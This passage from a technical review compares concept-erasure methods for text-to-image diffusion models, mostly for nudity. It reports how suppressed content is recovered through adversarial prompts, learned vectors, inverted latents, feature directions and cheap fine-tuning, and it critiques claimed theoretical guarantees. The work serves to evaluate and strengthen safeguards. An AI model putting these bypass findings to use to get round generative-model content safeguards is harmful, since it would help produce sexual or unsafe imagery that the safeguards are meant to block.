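| EraseDiff | 100% | −93% | −84% | 73.1 |
| ACE | 99.5% | −15% | 0% | 18.3 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −12% | −5% | 17.8 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −4% | −7% | 18.2 |
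| UCE | 93.5% | −2% | +1% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −9% | −11% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −37% | −17% | 18.8 |
| RACE | 84.5% | −22% | −15% | 19.1 |
| SPM | 59.0% | −3% | 0% | 18.0 |

The model treated with AdvUnlearn lost nearly two thirds of its score on the rewritten prompts and often left out the first of two objects, even though its FID was close to the original model's 17.9. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that neither FID nor the CLIP score shows whether harmless related concepts survive. Most papers in this field rely on those two measures, so they have probably underestimated the damage.

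A second composition test covered 12 of the methods. SalUn, EraseDiff and a third method, Scissorhands, failed almost completely. The other nine drew a single object correctly in 92% of images on average, the same as the original model. Their average fell from 35% to 27% for two objects, from 71% to 67% for colours and from 28% to 26% for counting. Komaei Koma and colleagues also report a large relative fall for positions, but the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of images, so the absolute fall was small.

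They attribute the damage to shared parts of cross-attention, which carry both the unwanted concept and the links between objects and their colours. That can't be the whole explanation, because UCE edits only cross-attention and kept its average composition score. UCE still did some damage that the average doesn't show, since its rate for two objects fell by 24% while its score for shapes rose by 16%.

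None of the three studies separately tests painted nudes, sculpture or medical illustrations, so the methods' effect on these legitimate images is unknown. If a detector flags a nude in the style of an old painting, a method may even score better on the usual tests by removing it. Chen and colleagues found that people and classifiers often disagreed over abstract or artistic images.

### Whether stronger suppression costs more

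Within a single method, stronger removal usually lowers image quality. Safe Latent Diffusion removed 58% of unsafe images at its medium setting and 92% at its maximum, while FID rose from 24.0 to 33.4 (higher is worse). Raising ESD's strength had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also found that methods trained on more images of the unwanted content produced worse pictures.

The relation is looser between methods. As a rough check, across all 17 methods in the table above, the rank correlation between nudity removed and loss on the rewritten prompts is about 0.6, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The rank correlation between nudity removed and loss on composition is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few methods. Stronger suppression is therefore more clearly associated with damage close to the concept than with damage far from it, as the overlap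 argument predicts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between unsafe images removed and FID is about 0.5.

MACE and RACE removed less nudity than UCE and damaged harmless images more, so on these prompts, at least, a developer could improve on both by switching to UCE. Both versions of ResAlign removed all the nudity, but the safety version lost nearly four times as much on the rewritten prompts. The test was too easy to show whether that version removes nudity more reliably. Even with no failures on 200 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level.

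In tests without adversarial prompts by Komaei Koma and colleagues, UCE, ACE and the quality version of ResAlign each removed more than 93% of nudity and kept composition nearly intact, so they appear to avoid the trade-off. Moon and colleagues found that adversarial prompts produced unsafe images with UCE almost as often as with the original model, which suggests that UCE preserves composition partly because it changes the model so little.

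Receler is a better candidate. It had the lowest rate of unsafe images in one study, and in another it removed 95% of nudity with a loss of 4% on the rewritten prompts, but its score on the test of related words fell by almost half. Safe Latent Diffusion suppressed about as much as ESD in that study and kept 54% of the related words, compared with 12% for ESD, presumably because of its threshold. However, anyone with the weights can switch the method off.

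The most favourable claim comes from *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which introduces another method that works during generation. On the I2P prompts, it left at most one image that NudeNet classified as nude, compared with 55 for ESD and 123 for MACE. Its FID was 12.2, better than the original model's 14.0. COCO's lack of nudity may explain this gain, as with ESD's similar one, and FID would not reveal missing people. Tests with rewritten prompts would show whether the method is a real exception. All these results describe existing methods and don't establish a theoretical limit on what a better one could achieve.

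### Which rankings hold

ESD, UCE and MACE appear in all three studies. The table gives the proportion of unwanted images that each removed.

| Method | Moon: unsafe content | Chen: three themes | Chen: nudity, I2P | Komaei Koma: nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 7% | 26% | 49–65% | 93.5% |
| ESD | 47% | 5% | 64–72% | 93.0% |
| MACE | 47% | 34% | 65% | 89.5% |

Each method comes last in at least one column. The columns differ in what counts as unsafe, which partly explains why they rank the methods differently. Moon and colleagues used Q16, which flags inappropriate content of any kind, while Komaei Koma and colleagues looked only for nudity, using prompts chosen to produce it. The ranking also depends on the prompts, even with the same detector. When Moon and colleagues ran their models on I2P instead of their own prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion moved from third place to first and Selective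 Amnesia from second to fifth.

The words chosen for erasure also affect the results. In a small test with negative prompting, Chen and colleagues found that steering away from "nudity" removed all the unsafe images from prompts about nudity and 60% of those from prompts about genitalia. Steering away from "genitalia" removed only 15% of the unsafe images from prompts about nudity. Novello and Tonello found that the best wording depends on both the model and the method. A comparison that gives every method the same words may therefore be unfair.

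The studies agree more about how much each method damages other images than about how much it suppresses. Of these three methods, MACE had the worst FID in all three studies. AdvUnlearn suppressed well but damaged harmless images in both studies that tested it, and SPM suppressed little and did little damage in both. SalUn's results vary most. It left other objects and styles largely intact on UnlearnCanvas, but when Komaei Koma and colleagues tested it, only a third of images showed single objects correctly, so its training settings probably matter more than the method itself.

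Even for nudity alone, papers use different detector settings. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts an image as nude if its NudeNet score is above 0.45, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 and counts feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. Removing bare feet improves a method's score under that definition but worsens it on Chen and colleagues' measure of excessive erasure. Bui and colleagues' results showed that changing the threshold alone can reverse the order of two leading methods.

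NudeNet matched the human labels for 81.8% of images in Chen and colleagues' study. Only 16% of the images showed nudity, so labelling every image safe would have matched 84%. NudeNet can still detect a large drop in nudity, but small differences between methods mean little. The choice of detector matters even more for other themes. One classifier detected only 16% of the images that people labelled as horror, while the question-answering model Chen and colleagues chose detected 95%.

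Newer tests try to correct these faults. Xiang and colleagues count an image as containing nudity only if it meets two conditions. A vision-language model must answer yes to two questions about the image, and either its answer about anatomy must be especially confident or NudeNet's score must be at least 0.70. They set the cut-offs on 83 labelled images and used the same ones for every method. In their nudity tests, Kil and colleagues put broken images in a separate category, including those in which no recognisable person remains.

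## Whether an erased concept is removed or only harder to reach

Benchmarks mostly count what an erased model draws from prompts, which doesn't show whether it can still draw the erased concept. A diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a string of random letters, so a model that draws a meadow when prompted with "church" may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may only have stopped connecting the word with them. The difference matters most when people have the model's weights, because they aren't limited to prompts.

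### Avoidance and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an edit can suppress a concept. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the image, while destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to generate the concept even without a prompt.

Bayes' rule, from which ESD's target follows, also shows where the two differ:

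P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

Avoidance changes P(c | x), which determines the pictures that the word selects. Removal lowers P(x), the chance of drawing picture x without a prompt, for every picture that shows the concept. Suppose one in 200 pictures drawn without a prompt contains a church. After avoidance, the word "church" might produce a meadow, but the share of unprompted pictures with a church would stay the same. After removal, hardly any unprompted pictures would contain one. The word "church" would still favour pictures of churches, so the model would draw the nearest thing it could, perhaps a barn.

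ESD's formula asks for removal, but its training loss covers only the concept's name, so the method could achieve avoidance and nothing more.

If an edit only redirects the word for a concept, inputs that don't depend on that word should still produce the concept, and the pictures that replace it should vary. If the edit removes the concept, no input should produce it, the model should keep drawing the same closely related concept in its place, and the edit should do more damage to related concepts in general.

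### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. They included two methods that act on the whole denoiser. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that pictures of the concept become less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original weights by the opposite amount:

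w_new = w_old − β · (w_copy − w_old)

If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in the copy, it falls to 0.47 in the erased model at β = 1.

The published study uses four kinds of probe besides adversarial text:

- Visual context gives the model part of a picture of the concept, or an unfinished picture from the original model, to complete.
- Trajectory probes add random noise while the model generates a picture.
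- Classifier guidance steers the picture with a separate network that recognises the concept.
- Concept tracing restores nothing, and instead follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, with figures from Lu and colleagues' preprint. The last column shows the same share for concepts the model should have kept.

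| Method | Concept's name | Adversarial prompts | Vectors in place of words | Added noise | Unfinished picture | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 27% | 71% | 22% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 4% | 21% | 66% | 31% | 55% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 7% | 58% | 13% | 45% | 72% |
| ESD, other layers | 1% | 17% | 32% | 28% | 37% | 70% |
| Task vector | 2% | 10% | 6% | 11% | 6% | 60% |
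| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 6% | 1% | 21% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods look equally effective when the prompt is the concept's name, but their results differ on the other inputs. UCE and both versions of ESD fail every recovery test in the table, and Lu and colleagues class them as avoidance. Gradient ascent passes every test and comes closest to removal.

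Neither account fully fits the remaining methods. RECE withstands adversarial prompts about as well as gradient ascent, but it fails when vectors replace the words or when the model is given an unfinished picture to complete. STEREO resists everything except the unfinished picture, where its rate rises from 3% when the original model stopped earlier to the 21% in the table when it stopped later. The task-vector method does well on most tests, but it could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

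Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Their group includes developers of ESD and UCE, so the poor results for those two methods are unlikely to reflect bias against them.

The test with a missing region supports the division less than the other tests do. The classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the part from the source image, and detected the concept in 62% to 69% of images after every method, compared with 78% for the original model. A similarity score for the filled-in region alone is more informative. ESD's version for the other layers restored less of the concept on that score (23.9) than gradient ascent did (24.8), and the original model scored about 29.

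Extra attempts explain part of the rise from the first column to the noise figures, because the researchers ran the noise probe several times and kept the image most similar to the concept. But STEREO and gradient ascent stayed at 3% or below under the same selection.

General damage to the model can't explain the whole gap in recovery rates between gradient ascent and UCE. Such damage can look like removal, because a model that draws everything badly also draws the erased concept badly. Gradient ascent kept 52% of other concepts recognisable, compared with 75% for UCE. A difference of that size would lower UCE's 71% recovery rate with vectors to about 50%, but the measured rate for gradient ascent is 1%. Damage concentrated around the erased concept could explain more of the gap, but we would also expect heavy damage there if the concept had been removed.

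In the cases Lu and colleagues report, concept tracing is consistent with the division between methods that remove a concept and methods that avoid it. As they strengthened the erasure, gradient ascent and the task-vector method moved steadily towards one consistent replacement, while ESD produced varied pictures like those from an empty prompt. They add that an avoidance method can also settle on a consistent replacement, so this alone isn't reliable evidence of removal.

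### Starting from something other than a prompt

Image-editing and personalisation programs routinely give a diffusion model inputs other than words, so the question matters in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tests. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of input: text prompts, learned embeddings (vectors fitted to example pictures) and inverted latents (starting noise calculated from an existing picture). They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and birds, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often the erased classes still appeared in its images.

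| Model | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Receler includes adversarial training, and in this test adversarial prompts produced the erased concept no more often than ordinary prompts did. For the methods without such training, inverted latents raised the rate above 90% when testers had full access to the erased model and used an empty prompt, which is close to the unmodified model's rate on ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept.

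The proposed defence, IRECE, finds the part of the latent that belongs to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest condition, it lowered the rate at which the concept reappeared by up to 40%. Like other methods that run during generation, it is little use for openly released models. It locates the concept with attention maps from the original model, so an operator has to keep an unerased copy running beside the erased one.

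### Restoring the missing signal

Neither study tested nudity. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, using a method called SAE-Audit. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, trained on the original model, to find internal features that respond to a concept and respond more weakly after erasure. It then supplies those feature directions to the erased model and checks whether the concept returns, without changing the prompts or weights.

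The audit covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts. It uses only tests in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model didn't, so the rate at which erased models draw the concept without any intervention is zero. For nudity, five of the six methods had enough of these tests.

| Method | Nudity, original feature directions | Nudity, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 77% | 0% |
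| SPEED | 74% | 0% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 71% | 6% |
| UCE | 59% | 5% |
| ESD, other layers | 48% | 0% |

The original model produced nudity in 91% of its images. Directions taken from a different concept produced no nudity in the erased models, so producing it takes the right direction, not just a strong push towards something meaningful.

The version of ESD that retrains the layers outside cross-attention had the lowest rate here. It also did 34 points better than the cross-attention version when Lu and colleagues replaced words with vectors. Both results fit Gandikota and colleagues' advice to retrain those layers for nudity, but nudity still came back in almost half of the tests.

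Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, with good reason. They divided the prompts by type of scene and held one type back for testing, so each figure for nudity rests on at most 40 images from four prompts. Earlier test results influenced the design, and some later runs reused test scenes the researchers had already inspected. The table also reports the better of two audit versions for each method. That choice made little difference for nudity, since the five selected figures average 66%, the same as when one version is used for every method.

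In the exploratory results, cats returned in 76% of tests after UCE. The rate was much lower when the researchers fixed the intervention beforehand and generated new scenes. The detector then found cats in only 7 of 48 images (15%), against none of 48 with random directions. The effect is probably real, but it fell short of the 20-point margin that Shi and colleagues had required for a recovery. A separate human check gave stronger evidence of recovery. Three raters judged that 10 of 20 images showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 with random directions. On a fast version of FLUX, the intervention restored a breed of dog in 11 of 48 images and random directions did so in 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody has yet repeated the nudity test in this stricter form.

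Detectors also count fragments of an object as the object. Some images detected as cats showed patches of fur without an animal, and some restored bicycles filled the picture with repeated frames, leaving no room for the person in the prompt.

The audit restored objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39. Recovery of Van Gogh's style never exceeded 15%, and Monet's never returned. However, a simpler kind of direction, without the selection of features, revived the brushwork of both painters, so failing to restore a style with one probe does not show that the erasure removed it.

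### How much the probes supply

All these tests face the objection that if a probe supplies a description of the concept, the erased model may be following that description even if it has kept no knowledge of the concept itself. Shi and colleagues concede this. Their autoencoder and the directions it provides both carry information from the original model, and the directions can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They list three possible explanations for a recovery: the erasure may have weakened a signal that the model still uses, the intervention may bypass the blocked route, or the model may build the concept from the information supplied. They leave open how much the erased model has retained.

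The objection is strongest for inverted latents. A latent for a picture 512 pixels wide holds 16,384 numbers, enough for the decoder to rebuild the picture. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent preserves information about the concept. Turning a picture into starting noise and back is close to a reversible calculation, so a network that had never learned about airplanes might still reproduce much of the airplane in the picture. The rate above 90% may therefore reflect information stored in the latent as much as knowledge left in the network's weights. The text-free test by Xiang and colleagues has the same weakness, because it also starts from a picture.

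A learned vector supplies far less, a few hundred numbers in place of a word. But as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in the AdvUnlearn paper, such a vector can make a model draw things it never saw in training. SAE-Audit's directions stay the same for every test prompt, so they can't contain the layout of any particular picture. The erased model must supply the body's position, pose and lighting, so at least that part of the ability survives, though some of it is general skill at drawing people, which a developer would want to keep.

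Added noise carries no information about the erased concept, although choosing the best image afterwards introduces some. With the ordinary prompt, adding noise still brought concepts back in 22% to 31% of tests after erasure with UCE and ESD. This is the cleanest evidence that erasure makes concepts harder to reach rather than removing them, but it covers objects and styles, not nudity.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can recover an erased concept. They assume that traces of the concept remain and conclude that the model has a nonzero probability of generating it. This does not show whether the concept was removed or is only harder to reach, because Gaussian noise gives every possible picture some tiny probability, including pictures of things the model never learned. A measured rate of 31% is therefore much more informative than the proof.

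The outcome of a probe depends partly on the erased model, not only on what the probe supplies. The same unfinished pictures led to recognisable concepts in 62% of cases after UCE and 3% after gradient ascent. This difference could come from either retained knowledge or the ability to use a hint.

A better control would be a model that never learned the concept. Researchers could train two models from the same starting weights, one with pictures of the concept and one without, then erase the concept from the first and give both the same probes. If the erased model recovered the concept much more easily, it must have kept some of what it had learned. Creţu and colleagues already trained pairs of this kind to study data filtering. The three probe studies compare erased models with the original, with each other or with random interventions, which doesn't settle whether the concept was removed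 or only made harder to reach.

A developer worried about misuse may care less about where the information comes from than about who has it. SAE-Audit and the test with unfinished pictures both require the original model, and anyone who has that can generate the suppressed content directly. These probes are therefore better evidence of what an edit did inside the network than of a practical threat. Learned vectors and inverted latents require only example pictures and the erased model. Someone with the model's weights can also try to recover the content by fine-tuning.

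### Removal as zero mutual information

None of these tests can prove that a concept is gone, since an untried input might still restore it. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, claim a mathematical guarantee for their method, SCORE. Let C be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the picture. They define removal as

P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

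This is the same as zero mutual information between C and X:

I(C; X) = Σ P(C, X) · log₂ [P(C, X) / (P(C) · P(X))] = 0

Mutual information measures how much the picture reveals about whether the prompt contained the concept. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit when half the prompts contain the concept. SCORE trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict from the picture whether the prompt contained the concept, and trains the diffusion model to make its predictions less accurate.

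The definition measures the wrong thing, because C describes the prompt and not the picture. A model that drew nudity in 17% of its images whatever the prompt said would count as fully erased, since prompt and picture would be independent. A model that answered every request for a naked man with a clothed man and every request for fruit with fruit would fail, since anyone could tell from the picture which kind of prompt produced it. A developer needs a limit on the probability that the picture shows the concept, for every input a user might try.

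The claimed protection against adversarial prompts also fails because the proof doesn't establish independence for "every input". Fu and colleagues argue that if I(C; X) = 0, the same holds for any distribution of adversarial prompts, because those pictures come from "the same model distribution". That assumes what the proof should show. I(C; X) is an average over the prompts used to measure it, so it would still be zero if a model produced landscapes for every prompt in that set and nudity for one strange string outside it. The lemma also covers only prompts, not inverted latents or changes inside the network.

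Each further attempt raises an attacker's chance of producing at least one image of the erased concept. A related theorem states the opposite, that an adaptive attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But its argument treats success as guessing whether the prompt contained the concept, which attackers already know because they wrote the prompt.

The bound on what remains after imperfect erasure is wrong as stated. With e* for the error rate of the best possible discriminator, Fu and colleagues claim

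I(C; X) ≤ log [1 / (1 − 2e*)]

If the discriminator never errs, e* is 0 and the formula limits the remaining information to zero, even though the picture then reveals C completely. If the discriminator can only guess, e* is 0.5 and the limit is infinite, although the leakage should vanish in this case, according to the paper. The proof uses Fano's inequality to cap the uncertainty that remains about C once the picture is known. This sets a minimum for the mutual information, but proving the theorem requires a maximum.

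A correct bound does exist. If p is the probability that a given picture came from a prompt with the concept, the uncertainty about C is at least 2 · min(p, 1 − p) bits. Averaged over all pictures, this is at least 2e*. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, it follows that

I(C; X) ≤ 1 − 2e*

An error rate of 45% would then leave at most 0.1 bit. But e* is the error rate of a perfect discriminator, and SCORE trains a small one, which may fail to separate two sets of pictures that a better network, or a person, could tell apart. Fu and colleagues try to address this with a standard result on sample size, but that result only compares a network's error on its training sample with its error on new data. It doesn't show that the network is as good as possible. Their convergence argument also assumes that the discriminator is perfect at every step and that training reaches equilibrium.

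The claimed lower bound on lost quality is

L_fid + α · I(C; X) ≥ β

L_fid is the average FID between the old and new models on prompts without the concept, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the model's capacity. If erasure were perfect, I(C; X) would be zero and L_fid would be at least β, so some damage would be unavoidable. The paper only sketches a proof, which assumes that the network has limited capacity and that erasing the concept must change weights that other prompts also use. The paper doesn't define capacity or give a way to calculate α and β.

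The claim that the bound holds for "any erasure method" is false. A program could replace each prompt that contains the concept with a random harmless one and leave all other prompts alone. Harmless prompts would produce the same pictures as before, so L_fid would be zero. Both kinds of prompt would lead to the same distribution of pictures, so I(C; X) would also be zero, and the sum couldn't reach a positive β. A similar bound might hold for methods that edit shared weights, but a proof would first have to specify precisely how the weights are shared.

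According to a further theorem, the minimum damage grows with a concept's entanglement, defined as the mutual information between C and pictures from prompts that don't mention the concept. But C is always 0 for those prompts, and a constant has no mutual information with anything, so every concept has zero entanglement. The theorem also doesn't specify the function relating entanglement to damage, except that it is increasing.

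Experiments provide better support for the trade-off itself. Across the seven methods that Lu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between recovery with vectors and accuracy on other concepts is about 0.93, so the methods that resisted recovery best also tended to reduce accuracy on other concepts the most. With so few methods, one exception could change that figure considerably, and SCORE's theorems don't rule one out.

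## What further training does to suppressed content

The probes in the last section didn't change the erased model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. Many people do this for harmless reasons, such as teaching the model a new drawing style. This training can bring back an erased concept even if none of the new training images show it.

### Why a small change can undo an erasure

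Erasure is a small change compared with the model's long original training. ESD takes about an hour, and UCE changes only about 2% of the denoiser's weights, so the erased model stays close to the original and keeps most of what it learned. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a similar pattern in networks with a final classifier layer, where unlearning mostly misaligned that layer with its input features and the features remained.

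Further training can reverse the correction without aiming at the concept. Let g_tune be the gradient of the new training loss and g_erase the gradient of the erasure loss. One training step of size η changes the erasure loss by about

ΔL_erase ≈ −η · (g_tune · g_erase)

If g_tune is (0.6, 0.8) and g_erase is (−1, 0), their dot product is −0.6. The erasure loss therefore rises by 0.6η, which means the erasure is slightly weaker.

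Erasing a concept also damages related concepts, and harmless training that repairs them may weaken the erasure. Training on pictures of other people, for example, restores the model's damaged ability to draw people, probably by changing the same weights that the erasure changed. If the gradients for the erasure and the harmless training were unrelated, they would be almost at right angles in a network with hundreds of millions of weights, and the training would do little to the erasure.

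### Concepts that return after harmless training

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then trained the resulting models on randomly chosen material of the same general kind as the erased content. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased content before and after the extra training. The erased objects were cars, ships and birds, and the last column covers violence, hate, harassment and self-harm.

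| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| Scissorhands | 8% → 89% | 40% → 99.9% | 40% → 85% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% | n/a |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The celebrity results are better evidence of retained knowledge than most of the probes. A learned vector or an inverted latent might supply the concept from outside the model, but nobody can work out one actor's face from pictures of other actors. So when ESD's rate rises from 14% to 95%, the faces must come from the model's weights.

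UCE was the exception. Its low rates for celebrities and objects barely changed, but it had removed too little unsafe content for its result on that content to mean much. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE holds because it maps the unwanted name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", and changes only cross-attention. Changing only cross-attention can't be enough by itself, because ESD lost its erasure even when it had done the same. UCE's low rate after harmless training also doesn't show that it removed the faces, since Lu and colleagues recovered most of its erased concepts without changing the weights.

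Other results for UCE are less favourable. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that concepts erased with either ESD or UCE often re-emerged after light further training. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects appeared in response to prompts for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. This happened on at least one task with UCE, ESD, MACE and SDD. It didn't happen with SalUn, Scissorhands or EraseDiff, but after the extra training, prompts naming the erased objects produced them in more than 90% of images with all three methods.

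### Nudity comes back more easily than a golf ball

None of those tasks involved nudity, but George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They took models with a concept erased and trained them on ten harmless concepts in turn, from close relatives of the erased concept to distant ones. When the erased concept was a golf ball, the ten ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards, and a classifier removed any training images that showed a golf ball.

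The researchers counted a concept as revived if the classifier found it in at least 30% of a model's images and the model's CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. For nudity, they used 20 I2P prompts, and the classifier flagged 95% of the images that the original model generated from them.

| Method | Nudity after erasure | Nudity after further training | CLIP score, before → after | Counted as revived |
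|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | 64% | 94% | 0.28 → 0.31 | Yes |
| ESD | 24% | 73% | 0.28 → 0.31 | Yes |
| SPM | 72% | 73% | 0.32 → 0.32 | Yes, before any training |
| MACE | 16% | 70% | 0.22 → 0.23 | No |
| Receler | 0% | 61% | 0.23 → 0.28 | No |

Under this rule, MACE and Receler count as resistant, although the classifier flagged most of their images. MACE's CLIP score hardly rose, so its images still matched their prompts poorly and some of the detections may be false positives. Receler's score rose along with its detections, which looks more like a real return of the suppressed content. Someone trying to keep nudity out of a product would care little whether the image matched the rest of the prompt.

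Receler did far better on other concepts. After its model had the same kind of training, the classifier found golf balls in 4% of the images, Van Gogh's style in 13% and dogs in 22%. With UCE, golf balls also stayed low, at 11%, but Van Gogh's style rose from 31% to 53%. Nudity may have returned much more strongly because it has so much in common with ordinary pictures of people. Twenty prompts are too few to rank the methods with much confidence, but a rise from 0% to 61% is too large to result from the choice of prompts.

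### Whether some return is inevitable

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a proof that erased concepts must return to some extent whenever the new training overlaps with them. They use a much simpler model that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix W. Erasure sets W to zero in a set of directions C that belong to the concept. They then show that the part of the training gradient lying in C has a minimum size:

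‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ

P_C keeps only the part in C, and γ measures how much C overlaps with the directions in which training on the new pictures changes the weights.

The inequality holds, but it doesn't depend on the overlap. In this model the gradient can be computed exactly, and its size in C is 2√(1 − αₜ) · √k, where k is the number of directions in C. This size is the same for any training pictures because it comes from the added noise, which has a component in every direction. If the new pictures contained nothing in C, training would teach the model to remove anything in C as noise, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. The definition of γ is also a problem, because γ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and that eigenvalue is zero if the training involves even one direction unrelated to the concept.

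So the proof doesn't establish that suppressed content will inevitably return. The reason to expect its return comes from the experiments, and those show large differences between methods, so a method that resists it may be possible.

### Training a model to resist relearning

One approach, used by an earlier method called IMMA, is to simulate someone training the model on unwanted pictures and change the starting weights so that this training goes badly. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which models treated with IMMA produced pure noise when someone tried to teach them an artist's style. The treatment also worsened the models' pictures of unrelated things and made the models harder to train for harmless purposes.

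GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues propose, tries to avoid this cost. It alternates between two kinds of update. One is ordinary training on safe pictures and can change the whole denoiser. The other changes only cross-attention and uses pictures of the unwanted content to reduce

L_immunize = −‖e(x) − ε‖² + β · Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − rⱼ‖²

Here x is a noisy version of an unwanted picture with its caption, e(x) is the model's noise prediction, and ε is the real noise. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting noise in such pictures. In the second term, zⱼ is the output of layer j and rⱼ is a set of random numbers with the same mean and spread, so training pushes the layer outputs for unwanted pictures towards random values.

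The second term is there because a model can give bad answers while its inner layers still represent the content well. If only the output is scrambled, later training may only need to unscramble it. If the inner layers hold little about the picture, the output can't reveal much either, because no information is gained between them. Suppressing the content at every layer should make relearning slower, though the loss doesn't measure relearning speed directly. Unlike IMMA, GIFT never simulates an attack during training.

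Abdalla and colleagues describe the alternation as a two-level problem and show that it differs slightly from adding the losses together. Taking a safe step and then an immunising step produces an extra term that favours weights on which the two steps conflict less. They credit this term with much of the method's ability to preserve harmless content. But any alternation between two losses produces such a term, and its size depends on the product of the two step sizes, so it is probably small. The regular training on safe pictures may account for most of the preservation.

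The tests covered 26 objects, ten artists' styles and explicit images, with separate pictures for the defence and the simulated attack. A model erased with ESD relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 training steps. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that, for an attacker, retraining an ESD model is essentially the same as retraining the original. GIFT blocked the style entirely for about 600 steps. The model then began to produce pictures much like those in its new training set, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

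On objects, GIFT resisted further training somewhat less than IMMA but kept pictures of safe concepts close to the quality of the untreated model's. Resistance can make a model less useful, since a model that learns nothing from unwanted pictures may also learn badly from wanted ones. Abdalla and colleagues regard the limited relearning as an advantage for people with harmless aims.

Like VisualErase, GIFT needs pictures of whatever it is meant to block, so it could block child sexual abuse material only indirectly, by blocking one of the concepts that such material combines.

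### What 2,500 steps cost

For explicit images, Kamachee and colleagues report that GIFT withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. That is far more than ESD's 100 steps for Van Gogh, but 2,500 steps still take little computing time. ESD's own training takes about 3.7 seconds per step, part of which is spent partially generating an image. Even at that slow rate, 2,500 steps would take about 2.6 hours on one graphics card and cost about $10 at the $4 an hour that Xiahou and colleagues assumed.

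These 2.6 hours fall far short of Creţu and colleagues' standard for a secure open model, which is roughly the effort of training one from scratch. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took nearly 60,000 times as many GPU-hours. Only one person needs to succeed at this further training, because they can then copy the modified weights for others without repeating it.

The figure also comes from one kind of attack on one model. Someone with the weights can choose whichever working attack takes the least effort, and no experiment can try them all. Where the untreated model is still in circulation, the easiest option may be to use it instead of the immunised one. The delay matters more for a new model with no unprotected equivalent, and for people who would give up if a first short attempt failed.

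### Hardening a model that is already erased

A newer defence leaves the original erasure in place and adds a short second stage. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, choose a few harmless concepts that look like the erased one and record the signals they produce in each layer. From these the program calculates the main directions that the harmless concepts use, and it removes those directions from every further update:

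g_new = g − g · P

P is the matrix that projects onto the protected directions. If the only protected direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, 0), the update becomes (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to that direction. SPEED restricts its edit in a similar way. For a model erased with ESD, the second stage continues ESD's training under this restriction. This stage takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning. Meta-Unlearning simulates attacks during training and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone retrains the model on the erased concept.

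The projection restricts only the developer's own updates, and whoever trains the model afterwards can move the weights in any direction. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive later training, although Aladawi and colleagues say it does. The projection does protect the model's response to the chosen harmless concepts. Any resistance to later training must come from where the second stage leaves the weights, and some of it may come simply from more erasure training.

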